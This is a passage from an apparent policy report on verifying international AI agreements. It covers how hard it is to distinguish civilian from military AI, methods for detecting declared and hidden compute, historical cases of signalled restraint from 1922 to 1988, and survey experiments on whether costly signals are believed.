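In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see.

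| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in silos | Warships and military aircraft |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology | Cyber tools, modern satellites, AI |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors need to look very closely in these cases, which exposes a great deal unrelated to the agreement.

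Nuclear technology, like AI, is hard to classify as civilian or military, since an enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Governments still let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their plants because nuclear facilities are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft.

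AI models have no isolated site for an inspector to visit. The same software can manage deliveries or coordinate a swarm of drones, and Vaynman and Volpe expect that armies could convert civilian systems in hours. To establish what a model is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and planned uses, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

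Their argument is more convincing for AI models than for the computers that train them. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, in which the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a visible industrial installation that needs power, cooling and parts from a few suppliers. But it may also do commercial and intelligence work, so its records are sensitive.

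A limit could also avoid the need to tell civilian uses from military ones by covering both. Between the world wars, governments could not tell whether a vehicle factory served civilians or the army. Coe and Vaynman note that those governments could have banned all mechanised vehicles, though this would clearly have hurt their economies. Similarly, if two countries capped every training run above a certain size, inspectors would have to measure each run but would not need to know its purpose. The countries would lose whatever medicine, science and business could have gained from larger runs.

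### A cartel to make military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose deliberately making military AI look different from civilian AI. Rocketry has a precedent. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used similar launch sites. By the 1970s, both countries had moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them, and outsiders could easily tell the missiles from the space rockets.

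The proposal for AI is a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards for military systems. The systems might have to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on separate hardware, or record their reasoning in a form people can audit. Members would check one another's compliance and supply advanced military AI only to countries that adopted the standards.

Vaynman and Volpe find several reasons for companies to join. Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from companies that stay out. Fear of exclusion led the American chemical industry to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention, because staying outside it could have meant losses of perhaps $600 million a year. Governments can also lower the cost of membership by providing enforcement that firms could not afford alone, as customs agencies do in the Kimberley Process, the scheme against trade in conflict diamonds.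 These reasons are plausible for firms that sell to governments, but weaker for a firm whose main goal is to reach AGI first.

The cartel's bigger difficulty is with states. Vaynman and Volpe concede that it could work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long or gain a great deal from one. In particular, being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its adversaries. The proposal thus assumes that no state could gain a DSA through AI, so a government that fears a rival could do so would have little reason to trust the cartel.

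A watermark also identifies only the systems that carry it. A state seeking dominance would leave it off, and would probably do its most important work in laboratories not classified as military. If automated AI research is the most likely route to a DSA, the decisive system might be a civilian research assistant for most of its existence. The cartel could make ordinary weapons easier to count and crises less confusing, but it would reveal little about whether a state was seeking a DSA.

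### Known sites and hidden ones

To be reassured about a rival's AI, a government has to believe that the rival's known data centres are doing what the rival says and that there are no others. Baker and colleagues divide verification the same way, into checks on declared computing and checks for undeclared computing, which could take place in a secret data centre or during unreported hours at a known one.

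Checking a known site is difficult, but inspectors at least have something to examine. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that, as a last resort, they can have the power cut and confirm that it stays off. No single observation can show that no hidden site exists. Inspectors have to search, and the value of finding nothing depends on how good the search was.

Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that its rival has a hidden cluster. If a search that would find such a cluster 40 percent of the time finds nothing, the government's estimate falls only to about 20 percent. If the search would succeed 90 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 4 percent. If the government would attack at any risk above 10 percent, only the better search would prevent an attack. American intelligence analysts faced the problem of weak searches in Iraq. They knew that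 Iraq was skilled at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them.

A cheating state will also choose the place where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 95 percent of violations at known sites but only 40 percent at hidden ones, the state will cheat at a hidden site, and the chance of catching it will be only about 40 percent. Better instruments at known data centres would then barely improve that chance.

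Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as AI becomes more efficient. Satellites can find large data centres, but a small one looks like any other building and employs fewer people who might talk. Most of the eight proposals for international agreements that they compared concentrated on controlling known sites. Tracking chips from the factory may help most. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a monitored building and would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Those chips would become less important as they aged, unless more efficient methods made them useful again.

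Cost and access make restraint hard to verify. Coe and Vaynman reject some scholars' argument that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. After the invasion, American investigators settled the question by searching the country thoroughly at modest cost. But Saddam could not have allowed such a search while the United States was trying to remove him.

### Which methods are ready

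Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. The table adds on-site inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses separately, and combines two methods that rely on staff.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Usable now, but labour-intensive and not continuous |
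| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or reveal them under questioning | Usable with little preparation, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Usable now without the rival's consent, but hard for others to check |
| Sensors | Devices compare a chip's power use, for example, with its declared work | Needs substantial research |
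| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and look for discrepancies | Needs substantial research, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their own activity | Some features exist, but probably not securely enough |

The methods that are ready depend mostly on people, and their results will differ between countries. Silence from staff at an American laboratory, who can go to the press, is better evidence of restraint than silence from staff in a country that imprisons leakers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but cites a judgment that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

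The technical methods are attractive because they might show that a state is complying while revealing little else. With a chip feature called Confidential Computing, a state could submit an encrypted model and its rival an encrypted test. The chip would run the test and reveal only whether the model passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues warn that a capable state could probably defeat current versions, and could also circumvent sensors and network taps until research has advanced considerably.

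Research since then has made progress mainly on monitoring known sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors need not trust the chips inside. This provides raw evidence of how a declared cluster is used but does not cover undeclared ones. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. An earlier study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*, explains that whether governments can reach an agreement at all may depend on whether they can verify it.

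Even excellent tools would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects similar disputes over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and expects opponents of any agreement to treat every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible. To narrow these disputes, Daley recommends that experts test monitoring methods before governments harden their positions. Scientists did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took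 two decades.

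## Historical cases: when rivals believed a show of restraint

Great powers have sometimes given up things that their rivals feared. Five of them agreed to scrap battleships in 1922, and the nuclear powers stopped testing their weapons in 1958. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced he would cut his armed forces by half a million men. Historians have some evidence of how the other side interpreted each move, but it is uneven. For the Soviet biological weapons programme, they rely heavily on interviews with scientists who worked in it.

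### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

The treaty allowed the United States and Britain roughly 500,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan roughly 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These limits were below existing levels, so most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of ships, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference. They also agreed to a building "holiday", which meant scrapping battleships still under construction and dropping plans for more (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons*). Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total to be scrapped at over 1.6 million tons.

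Rivals could see this restraint without sending inspectors, because a battleship has no civilian use and spends years in a shipyard. The restraint was also slow to reverse. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Its first new battleship, the *Yamato*, did not enter service until December 1941, seven years after the notice.

The treaty was much weaker evidence of Japan's intentions, since an aggressive Japan also had good reasons to sign. *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, points out that the treaty stopped Britain and the United States from fortifying new bases near Japan, which left Japan dominant in its own region. An American naval writer, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), thought that Japan had come to the conference because naval spending threatened it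 with ruin or revolt, and because staying away might have isolated it. American negotiators also didn't have to rely on Japanese sincerity, because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables and they knew the least Japan would accept.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan welcomed a pause in warship building at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 but resisted the 5:5:3 ratio for the American, British and Japanese fleets. Accepting a ratio meant agreeing in writing how strong each navy could be relative to the others, which a pause did not require. The United States and China would face the same difficulty if they tried to agree on how much compute each could have.

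The treaty also shifted the competition to cruisers. It limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. No navy then wanted a cruiser smaller than the maximum, and navies began racing to build 10,000-ton cruisers. A cap on AI compute could fail in the same way if it covered the largest training runs but left out another use of chips that turned out to matter as much.

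### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its tests at the end of March 1958, which embarrassed the US government more than it reassured it. President Dwight Eisenhower had already complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In August 1958 he offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three then hurried through a last round of tests in September and October, despite the halt the Soviet Union had announced in March.

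Outsiders could see most of this pause but not all. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and nine in ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The governments never agreed on who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is the fear that Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. American critics of the moratorium worked out elaborate ways the Soviets might cheat underground.

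The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly. Khrushchev had vowed for months not to be the first to resume testing, as reported in Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961). On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Moscow announced that it would resume. American intelligence learned of the announcement beforehand, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, but the White House had time to do little more than draft a reply. The Soviets began testing on 1 September, and by the end of October they had exploded a bomb of about fifty megatons. They had almost certainly been preparing during the moratorium, which prohibited only explosions and so let their scientists go on designing and building bombs. The United States tested underground again within weeks but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere.

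Time magazine reported that the pause seriously hindered American research on compact weapons. But a restrained state and an aggressive one would both have lost that research, so accepting the loss was poor evidence of good intentions. After Khrushchev broke his word, Time described Africans and Asians in a state of shock, and protesters who usually targeted the United States staged a sit-down near the Soviet embassy in London. The outrage did not stop the tests, and within two years Washington signed a treaty with the same leader. This supports Patell and Guest's doubts about whether foreign disapproval could hold a state to a promise about dominance.

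American officials concluded that limits on testing had to be verifiable. President John F. Kennedy insisted that any future agreement include inspection for test preparations as well as tests, Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another moratorium without verification. The 1963 treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory.

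### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The American programme had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that filled bombs and spray tanks (Tucker and Mahan, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, 2009). It had just come to fruition after 25 years of work (*Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology). Leitenberg told Congress that the Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and that the government converted the facilities (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

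The restraint was real, but the United States gave up less than it might seem. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to stop, explained in PBS's *Plague War* that the United States could already destroy whole countries with nuclear weapons, and that developing biological ones would only show others how to do the same. An American government bent on dominance would have had the same reason to stop, so even a Soviet official who fully believed Nixon could have concluded little about wider American aims.

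Washington did try to show what it had done. Journalists watched the Army dispose of the weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four around former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, and the building looked much as the Army had left it. Even a finished conversion might not have helped much, because scientists can study dangerous microbes for medicine or for war in similar laboratories, and an empty laboratory does not prove that the work has not moved elsewhere.

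By then the Soviet government had decided to build a far larger programme of its own, using genetic engineering. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such work, and then violated it for about two decades. The programme eventually employed some 60,000 people, according to The New York Review of Books. The convention provided no way to detect the violations. Britain's original draft had provided for verification, but the Americans and Soviets removed that provision when they negotiated the final text, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

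It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders disbelieved Nixon, but many people below them apparently did. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that the KGB, the Soviet security service, said in briefings that the Americans were still making biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet programme, probably argued that the Pentagon had just moved the work to companies and universities.

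The United States had encouraged this belief. From the mid-1960s it used double agents to feed Moscow false information about its chemical and biological weapons, and after Nixon's announcement the agents passed on the story that a secret programme survived. The deception ended in mid-1971, after the National Security Council learned of it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. However, it may have had little effect on the Soviet leadership. According to the University of Maryland slides, no available document from the Politburo, the leadership's ruling committee, mentions the deception, and no informant had heard of it.

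Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who later defected, came to think that the highest officials must have known there was no American programme, since their excellent spies had found no real evidence of one. If so, they believed Nixon and saw an opportunity to gain an advantage. Domestic interests also drove the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who promoted it, wanted money for Soviet genetics and reportedly said that the Communist Party would sooner pay for one weapon than for ten medicines.

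These accounts can all be true of different people. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known the American programme had ended but would not necessarily have told those below them. A country that restrains its AI could face the same problem, because the foreign officials who interpret its restraint may have budgets that depend on the threat. Alibek's account suggests that even a completely convincing signal can fail if the rival responds by trying to get ahead.

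### Gorbachev's cuts, 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 of its roughly 5 million troops within two years, without asking the West for anything in return. It would also give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

Documents from both governments, published in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008), show how much Gorbachev's announcement surprised American analysts. Two weeks earlier, analysts had written in an intelligence estimate that Moscow would prefer to trade cuts with NATO. They warned that the Soviets might present a reorganisation meant to make their units fight better as a unilateral cut. Douglas MacEachin, head of Soviet analysis at the CIA, was testifying to senators while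 Gorbachev spoke, and had just dismissed a rumour of very large cuts as unfounded. He admitted that anyone who had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier "would have been told we were crazy". Analysts had struggled to get even a prediction of 50,000 to 60,000 taken seriously.

The announcement impressed many natural skeptics. Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general and former NATO commander, called it the most significant step since the alliance began. The cuts were hard to dismiss because they reduced what Western governments feared most, the Soviet ability to attack across central Europe. They were also observable, and American intelligence tracked the withdrawals. It noted that Moscow could still change course, but that Gorbachev had a strong interest in being seen to keep his promise. By April 1989, some analysts had concluded that Soviet policy reflected a fundamental rethinking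 of the country's interests.

Others were unconvinced. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation noted that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits anyway and would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States, and asked whether Moscow would cut combat troops or construction battalions. The Los Angeles Times (1988) warned that Western parliaments might cut their defence budgets before any Soviet soldier left. Some allied officials seemed as worried that voters would believe Gorbachev as that he might be lying. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that senior Italians complained to an American envoy that they would find it harder to maintain defence spending.

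The most important doubters were about to take office. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush, thought the speech had created optimism with "a largely rhetorical flourish" and opposed an early summit. The sceptical analysts who worked on the April 1989 estimate accepted that Soviet policy had changed, but thought Moscow wanted time to rebuild its economy and might become combative again afterwards. This is the power shift problem, which withdrawing more tanks could not have solved. Bush and Gorbachev did not meet again until December 1989.

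Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that the optimists were right and that Bush's caution wasted a year. The Soviet documents support Gorbachev's sincerity about the cuts, but they also show that he was hiding the size of Soviet military spending. In November 1988 he told the Politburo that the country was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that publishing the figures would ruin his new foreign policy. So even a government that is sincerely cutting its forces may conceal the numbers that would help others judge the cuts.

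The sceptics also had a better case than Savranskaya and Blanton allow. While the tanks were leaving, the Soviet Union was still running its illegal biological weapons programme, and spent close to $1 billion on it in 1990. When American and British leaders confronted Gorbachev with a defector's evidence that year, he denied that the weapons existed. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Politburo had begun planning to destroy the stocks in 1986 because it expected foreign inspections under a future chemical weapons treaty, but advanced research continued. Gorbachev was withdrawing tanks that the West could count while lying about a programme it could not inspect. A rival that sees a country close some of its known data centres should therefore be slow to draw conclusions about its secret ones.

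### Why rivals believed some signals and not others

Rivals most readily believed in a state's restraint when it gave up large weapons that they were already counting and it could not quickly replace. That was true of the battleships, and mostly true of the Soviet tanks. The test moratorium was easy to observe, but either side could end it within days. Nixon's renunciation would have taken longer to reverse because the Army had destroyed its stocks, but Soviet officials could not rule out that the work continued elsewhere.

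Even the successful signals did more to convince rivals that a state was less dangerous than that it meant well. American negotiators in 1922 could accept the limits on Japan's navy without trusting Japan. In 1989, analysts who disagreed about Gorbachev's motives could agree that there would be fewer Soviet tanks in East Germany. This may be enough for a state that wants to avoid preventive action, since a rival's fear depends on how likely the state is to gain a decisive strategic advantage as well as on what it would do with one.

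It also mattered whether the restraint addressed the rival's main worry. Gorbachev's cuts did, but biological weapons were a lesser worry for Soviet planners, who were preoccupied in the early 1970s with American missiles and the Chinese border. If a government fears automated AI research most, a rival's promise not to put AI in its drones will do little to calm it.

### Was the signal only a symptom?

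A sceptic could say that these successes had little to do with signalling. Japan in 1921 and the Soviet Union in 1988 were both short of money. Gorbachev also spoke after four summits with President Ronald Reagan and a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. Perhaps weak states cut forces they can't afford, and rivals believe them because relations are already good.

Yoder gives a theoretical reason to take this seriously. Governments worry most about the intentions of rising states, because they will become more vulnerable to those states. They can worry less about a declining state, which will be less able to hurt them later and probably showed what it wanted when it was strongest. Misjudging Gorbachev in 1988 would have been much less dangerous for the West than misjudging a state approaching a DSA would be for any government.

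Still, Soviet weakness better explains why Gorbachev wanted cuts than why others reacted to them as they did. MacEachin had predicted that economic trouble would force Gorbachev to reduce the military's share of resources, but did not expect such large cuts. Analysts therefore learned something from the announcement that they had not learned from the Soviet economy or the earlier summits. Good relations do not fully explain the reaction either, because the incoming Bush team distrusted Gorbachev more than Reagan did, despite the same summits. The world's warm response in turn let Gorbachev abandon old policies faster, according to Anatoly Chernyaev, his foreign policy adviser.

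The moratorium gives the objection more support. It began when relations were poor, so good relations were not needed to start it. But talks on a permanent ban stalled after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and the moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis. Good relations may matter more for keeping a restraint that is easy to abandon than for starting one.

These four cases are too few to settle whether a show of restraint can convince a rival. Gorbachev's is the clearest success, but the Soviet Union was declining, relations were improving and the cuts were visible, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most. None of the four shows a rising state convincing a frightened rival that it would pass up dominance. The closest is the American naval offer of 1921. American power was growing at the time, but the offer came with matching limits on the other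 naval powers.

### How far the cases apply to AI

AI shares some features with each of these cases, but no single case is a close match.

| What the state gave up | Could rivals count it? | Who controlled it? | How soon could the state get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Navies | About four years for a new ship |
| Nuclear tests | Large ones, yes; small underground ones, not reliably | Governments | Within days, if scientists had prepared |
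| Biological weapons | Hardly at all | Governments, with related research in universities and companies | Uncertain, since the knowledge and much of the equipment remained |
| Soviet tanks and troops in Europe | Yes | The army | Fairly soon for withdrawn troops, longer for scrapped tanks |
| Frontier AI | Chips and large data centres, in part; algorithms, no | In the United States, mostly private companies | At once with idle chips; far longer if the data centres were never built |

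Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to battleships, since rivals can at least partly count them. But better algorithms can greatly increase what a fixed stock of chips can do, far more than new ideas could improve an existing battleship. A treaty that counted only chips would therefore reveal less each year about a state's AI capabilities.

A pause in AI training would be more like the nuclear test moratorium. The state would keep its chips, staff and plans, and its researchers could prepare for the end of the pause, as Soviet bomb designers apparently did during the moratorium. A training pause would also be harder to observe, because training runs do not produce the seismic waves and fallout that make nuclear tests detectable.

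Research on algorithms is closest to the biological case. It happens in ordinary buildings, the same work serves peaceful and hostile purposes, and closing one laboratory proves little about the others. In all four historical cases, a government could order its own forces or laboratories to stop, but Washington would have to compel or persuade private companies. If it shut down a government AI project while those companies carried on, Beijing would have better grounds than Smirnov had for suspecting that the work had moved.

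## Experiments and surveys: are signals of restraint believed?

Experimenters can make small-scale comparisons that historians cannot, since no one can rerun 1988 without the Soviet Union's announcement of cuts. They give people the same imaginary crisis, change one detail at random, such as how much a signal cost, and compare the answers. Because chance alone decides who reads which version, a large enough difference between the groups must come from that detail. However, nobody in an experiment risks losing a war, most participants have been ordinary Americans, and researchers have tested threats far more often than reassurance. The experiments most relevant to reassurance concern islands, military budgets and small sums of money, not AI.

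### Which costs do people find convincing?

In December 2017 Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. All of them read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek varied the kind of cost attached to the threat and the size of that cost, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the tied-hands version, for instance, X would bear the cost only if it failed to carry out its threat. Respondents rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

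| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost | Gain from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (could be chance) |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

When costs were low, only reducible costs made a threat more believable. With the other three types, a low-cost signal was rated slightly less believable than a costless one, though these differences could be due to chance. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a full one. If this also holds for restraint, a government that trims its data-centre plans by a few percent may be no more convincing than one that just gives a speech.

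The results are better evidence that large costs matter than that one kind of cost works best. Reducible costs showed the largest effect, which would favour Patell and Guest's idea of a forfeitable deposit, but much of that lead comes from a low score in the zero-cost version. X made the same threat in all four zero-cost versions, yet the scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek worded the description. That gap of 1.34 points is larger than the whole effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. At the high cost level, tied hands and reducible costs scored almost the same.

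Theory and intuition could differ most on sunk costs. In Patell and Guest's model, sunk costs never prove restraint, but Quek's respondents found threats with large sunk costs more credible. If people judge peaceful gestures the same way, an aggressive state could use sunk costs to gain trust it does not deserve.

People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring an informative signal. In earlier games that Quek ran with money at stake, players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but their opponents were just as likely to give way whether or not the player had paid. The cost was low, but in theory it should have been enough to distinguish more resolved players from less resolved ones.

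### Does trust grow in the laboratory?

Yoder and Haynes tested reassurance directly, using Kydd's game of two meetings. Their 321 volunteers, nearly all undergraduates, played it repeatedly at Purdue University for payments of up to a few dollars a game. Players knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. After the first meeting, they guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were. This let Yoder and Haynes compare how much a cooperative move revealed about a partner's type with how much players thought it revealed.

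The basic mechanism worked, in that riskier cooperation was a better sign that a player was benign and raised other players' trust more. When the first meeting was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves. That is not much above one half, the average of the three starting chances that a player was benign. When the first meeting was worth twice as much as the second, the share was nearly 85 percent.

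But the model predicted that two benign players would always cooperate in the second meeting under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. In practice, with all levels of trust combined, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 percent, when the first meeting was worth 60 percent as much as the second. Even when both players knew that the other was probably benign, the rate never exceeded 54 percent. When trust started at one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at medium stakes, where reassurance should have been easiest.

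Part of the reason was excessive suspicion. Even when a benign player could expect to gain by cooperating first, 43 percent of moves were defections. In one high-trust setting, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and defecting earned 65. Defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often than cooperators did (65 percent of the time versus 79 percent).

So prior mistrust weakens a good signal more than Kydd's theory suggests, but does not cancel it. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may calculate better than students and behave more as the model predicts. But officials also have much more to lose than a few cents, which could make them even more suspicious.

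### Stronger states are harder to believe

An assurance is a promise not to harm another state if it complies with a demand. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so, because a stronger state has more to gain by making further demands. In March 2018 they presented 1,028 Americans with an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Respondents also read either that China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam over another island chain or that it had since demanded more from Vietnam.

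Greater Chinese power made the assurance less credible, while a record of restraint raised its credibility by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The effect of the record did not differ detectably between a stronger and a weaker China. This is mildly encouraging for a state that leads in AI, since its past restraint might still make its assurances more credible once it is ahead. But regional superiority is a much smaller advantage than a DSA. The record was also unusually informative, because China was already far stronger than Vietnam and could have used that strength against it. An American government could build a similar record by showing restraint toward countries that have no frontier AI and little power to retaliate.

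In the scenario where China broke its deal, it had also bullied Vietnam, so respondents may have reacted more to the bullying than to the broken deal.

Other experiments have looked at shifts in power, which are closer to what rivals fear from AI. Respondents who read about a larger and more obvious shift doubted the rising state's promises more and were more willing to support force. When researchers asked people to explain their answers in a scenario with the United States as the declining power, some reasoned about what the rising state would do later, much as states do in the models. Others weighed the pros and cons of fighting or looked for a way to avoid it. A government that announces a breakthrough could therefore frighten foreign publics whether or not people there think about what it would do later.

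A rising state's actions can still reassure others. In another experiment, staff at American foreign-policy think tanks and members of the public read about an imaginary rising power whose foreign aid and investment either supported or challenged the existing order. Supportive actions generally lowered their sense of threat more than supportive words did, but words also helped substantially when the actions already matched them. This is some of the best experimental evidence for reassurance by a rising state, and some of the participants advise governments. But the experiment concerned aid, which a state seeking dominance could also give at little expense.

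### What does a broken promise cost?

A tied-hands signal depends on somebody punishing a broken pledge, and several experiments have tested whether people do. In one from May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up could count as a breach of an earlier commitment to peace. Because everyone read about a build-up, this design, unlike that of the island experiment, separates the effect of the broken promise from the effect of the aggressive behaviour.

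The broken promise reduced belief in future Chinese commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale, but reduced belief in Japanese ones by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. It had much less effect on respondents' support for the new policy, trust in the government, trust in its citizens and willingness to work with the government. Only three of these eight comparisons (four for each country) showed a significant loss, and China did not lose more than Japan on any of the four measures.

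This pattern is discouraging for a pledge not to seek a DSA, because the clearest penalty for breaking it, being believed less in future, would matter little to a state that had gained a DSA. The weaker reaction to Japan also supports Yoder's suspicion that allies might excuse the breach.

Evidence on voters at home is mixed. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues compared a president who backs down from a threat with one who promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then enters it. Americans disapproved of both, but more strongly of backing down. A later study, published in 2023, failed to replicate the penalty for entering a conflict, which fits Patell and Guest's doubts about American voters.

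A penalty also has to be visible from abroad. In a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, respondents expected a foreign leader to suffer at home for backing down from a threat, and they expected about the same penalty for a dictator as for an elected leader. If that holds for peaceful pledges too, Americans would not dismiss a Chinese promise just because Chinese leaders face no competitive elections.

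### Leaders, groups and hawks

Leaders, rather than ordinary citizens, decide whether to sabotage a rival's data centres, so it matters whether they read signals as the public does. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more credible to them, as they did to the public. This makes surveys of citizens more useful as a guide to leaders, at least for threats. Leaders still varied in how much they believed the signals, depending more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience.

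An observer's outlook may matter even more for reassurance. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied how Americans interpreted Iran's concessions in the 2015 nuclear deal. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most, so a costly signal drove opinions further apart. In formal models, by contrast, everyone who sees the same signal learns the same thing from it. If Kertzer and colleagues are right, a Chinese limit on compute could persuade American officials who already favoured cooperation but not hawks. Its effect would then depend as much on which group held office as on the size of the limit.

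Leaders also usually interpret signals with advisers. In a large group experiment described by Kertzer, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less after receiving new information. Resolve means willingness to fight, not a wish to dominate. But if groups are just as slow to revise their view of a rival's aims, a cabinet that has already decided its rival wants a DSA will be harder to reassure than its members would be individually.

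### How to test signals of restraint in AI

An experiment could compare the main signals of restraint in AI with one another. American respondents would read that China was about to take a clear lead in AI, and Chinese respondents would read the same about the United States. In the control group, the leading state would only give a speech denying that it wanted dominance. In seven other groups it would give the same speech and take one further step:

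- publish figures on its compute
- cap the growth of its compute
- pause its largest training runs
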